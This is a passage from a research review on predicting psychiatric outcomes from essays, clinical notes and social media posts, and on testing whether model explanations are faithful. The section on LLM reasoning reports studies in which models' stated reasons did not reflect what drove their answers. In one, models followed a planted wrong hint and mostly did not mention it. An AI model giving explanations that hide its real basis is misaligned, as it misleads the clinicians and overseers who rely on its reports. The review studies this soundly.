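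Even the regression would make a poor screening test. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it flagged 211 people, of whom 37 had symptoms, and missed 62 others who had them. It also distinguished people with symptoms from those without much better among men (AUC 0.813) than among women (0.660).

### Testing whether the lead is real

With only 99 cases in the test, chance has a large effect on AUC. The regression's 95% confidence interval (0.688 to 0.783) overlapped with BioBERT's (0.616 to 0.723), but the difference could still be significant because both models scored the same people. A person with symptoms but an untroubled childhood is hard for every model, so such cases lower both AUCs and have less effect on the difference between them. Kua and colleagues therefore used a paired DeLong test, which accounts for this overlap in cases when estimating how much the difference between two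 AUCs would vary from sample to sample. The regression significantly outperformed all seven transformers (p < 0.05).

Running seven tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value under 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Five of the seven leads had p-values below this threshold.

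A transformer's score also depends on random choices during training, such as the order of the essays. BERT came first among the seven transformers in three of the five training runs and last in another, so a researcher who trained each model once could have named almost any of them the best. The highest score in the 35 runs was 0.692, below the regression's 0.737. When the researchers repeated most of the work on a second machine, the averages stayed about the same but the predictions for individual people changed. Logistic regression gives the same weights each time for the same data, so retraining it on that data doesn't change a patient's predicted risk.

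The researchers also tested whether text improves predictions based on the six facts by adding one text score at a time to the regression. No model scored an essay it had been trained on, since a model can partly memorise its training essays, which would make its scores look more accurate than they are. The change in AUC ranged from −0.005 to +0.005, and no gain was statistically detectable. The confidence intervals suggest that any real gain is below about 0.015.

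### Why the essays added so little

The transformers could extract useful information from the essays. BERT distinguished girls from boys with an AUC of 0.991 and identified the third of children with the lowest ability scores with an AUC of 0.864. It was much worse at identifying the children whom teachers rated as most withdrawn (0.68) or most hostile (0.70), and the regression's inputs included those ratings.

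Kua and colleagues also split each transformer's risk score into the part the six facts could account for and the remainder. For BERT, the first part alone had an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.663 for the whole score. The remainder had an AUC of 0.542, close to chance. In effect, the transformer had learned to estimate a child's sex and ability from the essay, but the school had already recorded both more accurately.

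The LLMs, by contrast, had no training on the outcome and rated each essay for optimism, happiness, purpose and social connection. Earlier researchers had rated well-being in the same essays by hand. They found that each standard deviation of higher well-being was associated with 0.87 times the odds of later symptoms, after adjusting for the childhood facts. The figure for the largest LLM's ratings was 0.88, so it seems that the model did about as well as the human raters and that the limit is how much the essays reveal. An odds ratio of 0.88 is a weak signal, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.54 if the ratings follow a bell curve in both groups.

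The LLMs were small models from 2024, because the licence for the essays forbids sending them to an outside company. A stronger LLM that runs locally might do better, especially if instructed to look for distress instead of well-being. The result also does not apply to all children's writing and speech. Kua and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which speech at about age 11 predicted psychological problems up to six years later, beyond what human ratings of risk could predict.

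### Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in Danish records

Psychiatric notes contain far more about a patient than a school essay does. *Predicting diagnostic progression to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder via machine learning* (Hansen, Bernstorff and colleagues, 2024; published in JAMA Psychiatry in 2025) used the records of 24,449 patients in the Central Denmark Region. According to Aarhus University's *AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, the patients were in treatment for other, typically less severe conditions such as anxiety and depression. On the day before each outpatient visit, the software estimated whether the patient would be diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Text was the most useful source of information for these predictions.

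The team tried three ways of turning two years of notes into numbers. Two trainee psychiatrists listed 365 words for symptoms, and software counted them. TF-IDF scored up to 1,000 automatically selected words. Two versions of a Danish transformer, one with further training on the hospitals' own notes, converted each note into a vector. TF-IDF performed best, slightly ahead of both transformers. Hansen and colleagues conclude that most of the useful signal probably lies in specific words or short phrases.

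Their test put the transformers at a disadvantage, though. The software averaged the vectors of all of a patient's notes over two years, so one sentence about hearing voices would have had little influence among dozens of routine notes. Averaging also dilutes a rare word's TF-IDF score, but that score stays in its own column, whereas the transformer's vector mixes information about the word with everything else in the notes. A transformer that could pick out the important notes might have done better.

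| Outcome within five years | AUC at hospitals not used in training | Share of flags that were right | Share of all visits followed by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.80 | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.62 | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| Either | 0.64 | 13.0% | 5.6% |

The flagged visits in the table are the 4% with the highest predicted risk. For schizophrenia, a flagged patient was about five times as likely as the average patient to get the diagnosis, but the model flagged only about a fifth of the visits that came before a diagnosis. Adding structured data on diagnoses, drugs and admissions made practically no difference once the model had the notes. This is the opposite of the result with the essays, probably because psychiatric notes already contain a clinician's observations, much as the teacher ratings contained a teacher's.

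The Danish model is only partly interpretable. Its inputs are word scores, but the team fed them into gradient boosting, which was more accurate than logistic regression in every comparison. The ten most important words account for only about 3% of the model's total feature importance, so a short list of words leaves out most of what it uses.

### Suicide risk from codes and questionnaires

The largest comparison of simple and complex models in psychiatry used health records but not clinical notes. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors...*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) analysed 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people in seven US health systems. They took an existing logistic regression with about 100 predictors, such as past diagnoses, prescriptions and answers to a depression questionnaire. They compared it with random forests, neural networks and combinations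 of models built on about 1,500 predictors, including details of when and how often events had occurred.

| Outcome within 90 days of a visit | Regression with about 100 predictors | Best combination of models |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, after a mental health visit | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Suicide attempt, after a general medical visit | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Suicide death, after a mental health visit | 0.823 | 0.837 |
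| Suicide death, after a general medical visit | 0.816 | 0.836 |

These are AUCs, and the gains range from 0.008 to 0.020. If a health system acted on the 1% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk of an attempt, 10.4% of the visits flagged by the regression would precede an attempt, compared with 11.1% of those flagged by the combination. The combination also found 18.2% of the visits that preceded an attempt, while the regression found 16.0%. That is about 650 more of the 29,910 such visits in the test data, partly because the combination flagged about 3,000 more visits overall.

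A health system with millions of patients might think the extra cases worth the extra work. But Shortreed and colleagues point out that the larger model needs 1,500 up-to-date predictors for every patient, and heavy computation can slow down the record system that clinicians are using. The US Department of Veterans Affairs chose a simpler model for its own suicide-risk programme. The simple regression's one clear weakness was that it overestimated the risk for the patients it ranked highest. It gave the top 1% of mental health visits an average risk of 14.9%, but suicide attempts followed 10.4% of them. For the combination, the figures were 12.3% and 11.1%.

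*Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit to psychiatric specialty care*, a Swedish study of about 500,000 psychiatric visits, likewise found very small differences in performance between regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. The researchers suggest that later studies with the same predictors could use regression alone and gain interpretability with little loss of performance. They also expect that richer data, including the text of clinical notes, might improve the results of complex models.

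Neither study supports a claim about transformers, because neither used text. They show that once experts have turned a patient's history into well-chosen facts, combining those facts in a complicated way adds little accuracy. This supports the design that Joyce and colleagues recommend, in which an opaque model may extract the facts but an interpretable one makes the prediction. Neither study shows how much is lost when a note is reduced to facts.

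### Social media posts

Transformers lead more clearly on posts from sites such as Reddit. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zanwar, Wiechmann and colleagues (2022) tried to identify six conditions from single posts averaging under 100 words. They had about 1,850 posts for most conditions and a similar number from people without the condition. Their interpretable alternative to transformers measured 435 features of each post, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the share of sad or angry words. The last column shows results for these features combined with RoBERTa.

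| Condition | Readable features | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead over readable features | RoBERTa plus features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| ADHD | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Anxiety | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Depression | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| PTSD | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

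On average, BERT's F1 was 0.04 higher than that of the readable features, and RoBERTa's was 0.07 higher. Adding the features to RoBERTa still improved its results slightly.

Zanwar and colleagues present the feature model as explainable, but only its inputs are. A four-layer neural network combines the 435 measurements in a way that no one can follow. The researchers did not test logistic regression on the same features, so the table shows only what a transformer gains over a neural network with readable inputs. Its gain over a model that a person can check might be larger.

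The scores are also less impressive than they look. Half the posts came from people with the condition, so a program that called every post a case would have an F1 of about 0.67 for the cases, or 0.33 averaged over cases and non-cases. On either reading of the table, a single post is weak evidence of whether its writer has depression.

In *Efficient or Powerful?*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TF-IDF models with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and with an older type of neural network. They used a public collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, with labels such as "depression", "suicidal" and "normal". They concluded that the TF-IDF models and the neural networks performed about equally well on this medium-sized dataset.

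Their preprocessing may have helped to close the gap. Before training any of the models, they removed common words using a standard list, which includes "not" and "no". This removes only a few columns from a TF-IDF model, but ALBERT lost the words it needed to tell "I am not suicidal" from "suicidal". The list also removes "I", "me" and "my", although Zanwar and colleagues had found that Reddit users with depression refer to themselves more often. A fairer test would have given ALBERT the full sentences.

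### When the lead is large and when it disappears

The Reddit results suggest that the type of label matters. RoBERTa's lead was largest for stress, where human readers had judged whether the post itself was stressful. The labels for the other five conditions describe the writer, and the post may have nothing to do with them. A transformer's ability to process whole sentences helps most when the label depends on how the text comes across to a reader. When the task was to predict depression twelve years later, the clues in the text were so faint that this ability made almost no difference.

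Flexible models also need many cases. The transformers in the essay study had only about 320 people with symptoms to learn from, though this doesn't fully explain their lower scores, because adding essays stopped improving BERT while it was still well below the regression. Shortreed and colleagues had millions of visits, but only about one mental health visit in 4,300 was followed by suicide death within 90 days. A random forest with 1,500 predictors had an AUC of 0.794 for predicting these deaths, worse than the simple regression's 0.823. The two models were nearly equal at predicting suicide attempts, which are far more common.

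With small datasets it is easy to mistake luck for a lead. Arcan (2026), in *From Baselines to Preferences*, tested many configurations on 189 interviews, which a person had conducted through an on-screen character, and sorted each into one of four combinations of anxiety and depression:

| Method | Best macro-F1 | Best run's weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with boosted trees | 0.338 | 0.648 |
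| BERT | 0.352 | 0.664 |
| LLM trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with rebalanced data | 0.380 | 0.597 |

The LLM ranks first when the four labels count equally and last when common labels count for more. Each figure is the best of several runs, which favours methods whose results vary more. Averaged over their settings, the LLM scored 0.329 and BERT 0.339. Arcan found that changing only the length of text that RoBERTa read at a time moved its score from 0.341 to 0.188. One of the other LLM training methods scored 0.120 in every setting, the same score a program would get by giving every interview the same label. These results give a service no good reason to prefer any of the three.

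The third condition is whether the people in the test resemble those the model learned from. Transformers are supposed to apply what they learn in one setting to another, and some have had further training on medical articles, hospital notes or mental health forums. Kua and colleagues tested five of these specialised transformers on the essays, and none was detectably better than the general version. Forum posts written by adults in the 2010s are poor training data for essays handwritten by eleven-year-olds in 1969. Further training on the children's own essays raised the average AUC of all seven models tested, by 0.007 to 0.026, but none of the gains was statistically significant after Bonferroni correction.

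Simple models also lose accuracy in new places. When the Danish team tested its word-count model at two hospitals in the same region as those where it was trained, AUC for either diagnosis fell from 0.70 to 0.64, although the hospitals share guidelines and a record system. The team attributes the drop to differences in patients or in how doctors diagnose. It did not test the transformers at the new hospitals, so the study does not show whether they would have lost less accuracy.

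### How readable weights expose a shortcut

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with the label in the research data but would be absent or meaningless in real use. In social media research, the labeling method creates a shortcut. Researchers cannot examine thousands of Reddit users, so they label people as cases if they say they have a diagnosis. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (2023) gives the example "I was officially diagnosed with depression last month". A model can then identify cases from such statements alone.

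Suppose a logistic regression learns from posts that still contain these sentences, with an intercept of −1.5 and weights of +3.2 for "diagnosed with", +1.1 for "depression" and +0.3 for "tired". The quoted sentence scores 2.8, a probability of 0.94. A person who has never seen a doctor and writes "I'm tired all the time and nothing feels worth doing" scores −1.2, a probability of 0.23. The model would do very well in a test on similar posts but would miss the people that early detection is meant to find. A reader can see the fault in the list of weights, because "diagnosed with" has the largest one.

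A transformer would learn the same shortcut from the same posts, but only its high score would be visible. The Reddit collection that Zanwar and colleagues used avoids this problem by excluding posts from mental health forums and posts that mention a diagnosis or mental illness. Such a filter has to cover both groups. If it covered only people with a diagnosis, remarks about mental illness would remain only in the comparison group's posts and become a sign of health. The filter also makes the task harder, which partly explains the low scores for ADHD and depression.

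A list of influential words is more useful for finding other shortcuts that are harder to foresee. In the Danish model, the ten most important words included "discharge", "the admission", "the game", "play" and "early morning". Hansen and colleagues checked the notes and found that the last three often came from descriptions of life on the ward, where patients play board games and a day's entry begins with the early morning. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict schizophrenia or bipolar disorder therefore came from identifying patients who had already been in hospital, which is a real predictor but one the psychiatrist already knows about.

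"The voices", also in the top ten, may be more troublesome, because a psychiatrist who writes about a patient's voices may already suspect schizophrenia, and the prediction would then only reflect that suspicion. The team had tried to limit this by making no predictions in the first three months of treatment. Even so, the model that used only structured data gave the longest warning before a diagnosis, although it was the least accurate. The models that used text recognised more patients but tended to do so later.

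The list of words still needed interpretation. A reader could not tell from "the game" alone that it referred to a hospital ward. The importance scores also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the risk, because gradient boosting records only how much the word helped. "Female friends" was the third most important term, and in the notes it could describe either a social life or the loss of one. Ding and colleagues note that logistic regression does show the direction. But if clinicians use a phrase in both senses, its weight would average the two.

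Developers can also look for shortcuts in a model they cannot read. Kua and colleagues checked how much of each transformer's risk score the six childhood facts could account for, and found that the transformers were largely recovering facts such as sex and ability. They warn that a text model could come to treat words typical of girls' essays in 1969 as signs of depression. Their check worked because they had already measured the childhood facts, whereas the Danish word list revealed board games, which no one had thought to look for.

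## Tests of whether explanations describe the model

Developers rarely have information like the childhood records Kua and colleagues used to check their transformers. Most instead use a general method that scores each word in a text. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, eight of 15 practitioners mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, two such methods. A hospital can audit a model with these scores only if they are faithful to the model, which Rudin doubts. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether they are, but seldom on psychiatric text.

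### How the main methods work

LIME makes many copies of a note, each with a different random selection of words removed, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original note. The weights of this linear model become the word scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that the linear model may fit the original model badly, and that the scores can change from one run to the next because the words are removed at random.

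SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

N is the set of all words in the text, S is a selection of them that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in S. The sum runs over every possible S. The last bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S, and the fraction makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the words could be added. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one.

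A transformer already computes attention weights, so they need no extra calculation. A developer reads from them how much each word contributed to the vector the model uses for its decision, and shades the text accordingly.

An LLM can also write out its reasons before or after its answer. It produces them like any other text, by predicting one token after another. No separate procedure checks these reasons against the computation that led to the answer.

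### What the scores do to "not suicidal"

Suppose a transformer estimates the risk that a patient is suicidal, and a researcher runs it on every part of the phrase "not suicidal". The outputs are invented:

| Words the model receives | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.1 |
| "suicidal" | 0.8 |
| "not suicidal" | 0.2 |

The model handles the negation well. Each word's SHAP score is the average of the changes in risk from adding it to the empty text and to the other word. Adding "not" changes nothing in the empty text and lowers the risk of "suicidal" by 0.6, so its score is −0.3. Adding "suicidal" raises the risk by 0.7 from the empty text and by 0.1 from "not", so its score is +0.4. The scores add up to +0.1, the rise in risk from 0.1 for the empty text to 0.2 for "not suicidal".

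The arithmetic is right, but a screen that colours words by their scores would show "suicidal" most strongly, as a sign of risk. A clinician could easily conclude that the model had failed to account for "not". The scores do not show that the effect of "suicidal" depends on whether "not" is there. A model that gave 0.3 for "not" alone and 1.0 for "suicidal" alone would get the same two scores, although in that model "not" triples the risk by itself. An n-gram model of single words avoids this loss because it is itself a sum of word scores.

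Other methods give other scores for the same phrase. The simplest is occlusion, which removes one word at a time from the full text and records the change. LIME's answer depends on how heavily it counts the copies that differ most from the original:

| Method | "not" | "suicidal" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| LIME, counting all four versions equally | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| LIME, ignoring the empty version | −0.6 | +0.1 |
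| Occlusion | −0.6 | +0.1 |

Every row is a correct calculation on the same model, but the word that matters more differs between rows. Krishna and colleagues described this "disagreement problem" in 2022, and it also appears in medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of a relative of BERT that sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The methods were SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. For each pair of methods, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring words from each and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists.

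The average index was 0.27, about what two lists of 20 words would have if they shared eight or nine. The closest pair, SHAP and LIME on an abstract about a heart drug, reached 0.53. The lowest, LIME and occlusion on an abstract from a vague "general" category, reached 0.04. The model found only 6% of the texts in that category, and the researchers suggest that disagreement between methods could warn that a prediction is unreliable. The idea is attractive, but the evidence is thin because they compared the methods on only one abstract per category.

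SHAP scores for longer texts can also vary because the software has to sample from the possible selections of words. A text of 20 words has more than a million. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each abstract to make the scores more stable, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the amount of computing SHAP needs on transformers limited its use.

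### Deletion tests

An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A model might flag a note because of a heading that only one ward uses, while the explanation given is the patient's hopelessness. A psychiatrist would probably accept that explanation and not notice the fault.

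To measure faithfulness, researchers usually delete words and run the model again. The two standard tests come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for text x, and let R be the words that the explanation highlights:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence in its label, so the prediction depended on them. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

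In the worked example, the model's label for "not suicidal" is "no risk", with a probability of 0.8:

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "suicidal" | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 |

Both tests favour "not". Whether the SHAP highlight passes them depends on the display. Software that marks the word with the largest score in either direction highlights "suicidal" and fails, while software that marks the words supporting the chosen label highlights "not" and passes.

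The tests sometimes disagree. For example, a note might read "Feels suicidal. Took an overdose last night", and a model might give a risk of 0.9 if it sees either statement. Highlighting only the overdose scores perfectly on sufficiency, because those words alone reproduce the 0.9. It gets the worst score a relevant phrase can get on comprehensiveness, because deleting those words leaves the risk at 0.9. Clinicians repeat themselves, so psychiatric notes must contain many such cases.

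Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two deletion tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third test, infidelity, can also disagree with them. It compares the change in output that the word scores predict with the change that occurs. They conclude that the choice of test is not neutral and that developers have to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. A nurse who wants to confirm one alert needs words that are sufficient. Comprehensiveness is the better test for a developer looking for a shortcut, who needs to see everything the model depended on.

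Deleting words also produces text that no clinician would write. A model's output for the few words left may reflect how strange the input is, and Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies that found this can distort the scores.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights became a popular way to explain predictions in the 2010s because models already computed them to make those predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested them on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

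Jain and Wallace tested whether a network's attention weights agree with other measures of word importance, and whether different weights would change its output. Neither held consistently. They compared attention's ranking of the words with a gradient method's ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On hospital discharge summaries, where the task was to recognise diabetes or tell two forms of anaemia apart, the average correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.47. For a simpler network that only averaged word vectors, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. In a hostile film review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste", but another set of weights that attended to "was" gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

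Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights, where they exist, do badly in a simple diagnostic test. The learned weights therefore hold some information that the alternatives lack, and the existence of alternatives does not prove attention useless. This defends attention against one argument, but it falls well short of showing that a clinician can read the shaded words as the model's reasons.

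*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use a method designed to measure that. Later work on transformers mostly supports this. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* found that a method based on attention alone often highlighted grammatical words. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), a preliminary check found only weak and inconsistent links between raw attention and a version of SHAP that scores pairs of words. Combining attention with gradients worked better, and one such method performed about as well as SHAP.

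Researchers have not settled which purpose-built method is best. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* recommends Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's responses as the input changes gradually from blank to the real text. It does so partly because the highlighted words were the ones that expressed feeling, which is evidence of plausibility. *XAI-Units* (2025) used a stricter test, fine-tuning LLMs to behave in a known way and then checking whether five methods could recover that behavior. Single-word deletion and a sampled form of SHAP did best. The study also notes that Integrated Gradients is difficult to apply to text because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another.

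### Experts' highlights are a different thing

Training a model on the passages that experts consider important might improve its explanations. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, tried this on about 129,000 cancer pathology reports, using a transformer that reads long documents to identify where in the body the cancer began. Specialists in cancer data had highlighted the relevant words in most of the reports, producing about 99,000 highlights averaging 14 words.

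Adding the highlights to the training data barely helped. The basic model's accuracy went from 88.5% to 88.8%, whereas adding the same number of further complete reports raised it to 90.3%. In another comparison, the researchers trained the model on only part of each report and tested it on complete ones:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highlights only | 80.1% |
| Reports with the highlights removed | 88.1% |
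| Complete reports | 88.5% |

The model hardly depended on the words that specialists considered decisive. These highlights cover only about 4% of a report, and the rest evidently contains enough other clues or repetition for the model to predict the label. This fits the highlights' low comprehensiveness scores. Showing a clinician the specialists' passage as the reason for the label would be convincing, but it would leave out most of what this model used.

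A second version of the model, with an extra attention layer, attended more to the words specialists had highlighted after training on both the reports and the highlights. Metzner and colleagues see this as a modest gain in explainability, though by their own definitions it is a gain in plausibility. They also acknowledge the controversy over using attention as an explanation.

Research on mental-health text often measures plausibility too, sometimes calling it faithfulness. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had mental health professionals mark the phrases that showed depression in 1,017 social media posts. Three LLMs then explained the signs of depression in each post. The paper defines faithfulness as the share of the marked phrases that appear in the LLM's explanation. Without example answers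 in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 0.62 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.46. An LLM could score 1 by listing every gloomy phrase in the post, so the score measures agreement with clinicians, not whether the explanation describes how the model reached its conclusion. An earlier evaluation, *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023), had people compare ChatGPT's explanations with the posts and rate the explanations for qualities such as reliability and completeness. These ratings have the same limitation.

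The experts' highlights may also be explanations after the fact. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes a collection of posts whose annotators first chose a suicide risk level and then marked the words that supported it. They marked evidence in all 1,024 posts above the lowest level and none in 588 of the 611 at the lowest level. A system can therefore do well on much of the evidence test by getting the risk level right and marking no evidence in posts at the lowest level.

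The survey *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2024) lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common measures of faithfulness, but published results on psychiatric notes are very hard to find. The best related evidence is like that from Kua and colleagues, who showed that their transformers' risk scores were largely estimates of sex and ability. They tested what the model used but did not test any explanation method.

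### Whether an LLM's stated reasons drove its answer

More recent work has concentrated on the reasons LLMs give for their answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical LLMs and credits one study with coming closest to a solution so far. In that study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

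Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly smaller LLMs and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed 23.3% of the time. Correct answers changed less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

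Correct answers probably rest on several clues more often than wrong ones do, which would be a less alarming explanation for the pattern that Bolla and colleagues found. If a note records that a patient wants to die, has stored up tablets and has written farewell letters, deleting any one of these should not change a sensible reader's mind, even though each is a real reason for the reader's judgement. Some answers would also have changed by chance without any deletion, since the least consistent model gave the same answer to an unaltered question in only 73% of its runs. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they removed only one step at a time.

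Their hint experiment is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A psychiatric referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have the same effect. A clinician reading the LLM's reasons would then see the diagnosis justified by symptoms, with no sign that it came from the letter.

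Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what a clinician wants from an explanation, which is help in foreseeing what the model will do. They used short written profiles, such as a patient's age, chest pain and test results, and 18 LLMs, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. An LLM judged one profile and gave its reasons. Other LLMs, acting as observers, then predicted its answer for a real profile that differed in one or two facts, once without the reasons and once with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons achieved:

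gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the reasons and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so every model's reasons contained some information about its behaviour. The average gain was 43% for the diabetes profiles but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve and hit the men.

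However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were misleading enough that all the observers predicted wrongly. When the researchers replaced a model's explanations with those of another company's model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 36% to 32%. A model's own explanations are therefore only slightly more informative than another model's. Mayne and colleagues add that an average gain may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

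Another test asks an LLM to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then runs the model on the edited text to see whether it does. A hospital could do this without access to the model's internal workings. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at making such edits. Prompts that steered the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would have marked, but fewer of them changed the answer, so a developer who judged the edits by appearance would have chosen the less faithful version.

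Some researchers doubt that tests of this kind suit LLMs at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an LLM can answer differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. Repeating each test many times would deal with the first problem. The second is more awkward for a hospital, because accuracy measured without explanations may not hold when the model is asked to give them.

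### Faithful explanations that do not help

An explanation can pass these tests without being useful. If the software highlighted every word of a note, the highlighted words alone would reproduce the prediction exactly, so sufficiency would be perfect. Deleting them would leave the model nothing to use, so comprehensiveness would normally be close to its maximum. But the clinician would still have to read the whole note. A deletion test therefore means little unless the researchers also limit the length of the highlight.

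Short lists of words can also be hard for clinicians to use. *CHiRPE* (2026), a paper on software that looks for a high risk of psychosis in interview transcripts, describes the two usual SHAP displays. One is a bar chart of single words without their context, and the other colours a whole transcript. Neither resembles the symptom summaries that clinicians use to make decisions. A single word can also be puzzling on its own, as "the game" was in the Danish model.

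Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that a psychiatrist has no time in a 15-minute consultation to interpret a SHAP chart. They propose that an LLM should translate the scores into a short clinical narrative. They assume that the scores are faithful to the model, and their proposal adds a step at which the LLM can misstate what the scores mean. For example, if a model correctly classifies a note that says "not suicidal" and its scores are "suicidal: +0.4, not: −0.3", an LLM might well write that the patient expresses suicidal thoughts, with some mitigating factors.

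## What clinicians say they want from explanations

Researchers have used focus groups, interviews and surveys to ask clinicians which explanations would help them, often for software that predicts suicide, depression or psychosis. Few of these programs analyze text. Among the psychiatric ones, *CHiRPE* is the most similar to systems that analyze notes, although it uses interview transcripts.

Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held ten two-hour focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, 24 of them from psychiatry. They discussed models that estimate suicide risk from record data such as diagnoses. At the end they tried a mock-up that showed an invented patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days and the main factors behind it. The researchers counted the groups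 that raised each theme:

| Theme | Groups (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see which factors contributed to a patient's score | 10 |
| Worried about legal liability | 10 |
| Wanted to see how a patient's risk had changed over time | 9 |
| Wanted proof of accuracy, or of an advantage over clinical judgement, before use | 8 |
| Wanted to know how the algorithm works or how it did in tests | 8 |
| Worried about a flood of alerts | 7 |

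Clinicians may want to see the factors partly because they worry about liability. Many participants feared that a court would hold them responsible if the software rated a patient as high risk, they did not admit the patient, and the patient then attempted suicide. A clinician who can see that a high score comes mainly from an overdose 15 years ago can at least record a reason for disagreeing. But Bentley and colleagues warn that clinicians may mistake the factors for causes. If missed appointments raise a patient's score, persuading the patient to attend may not lower the risk.

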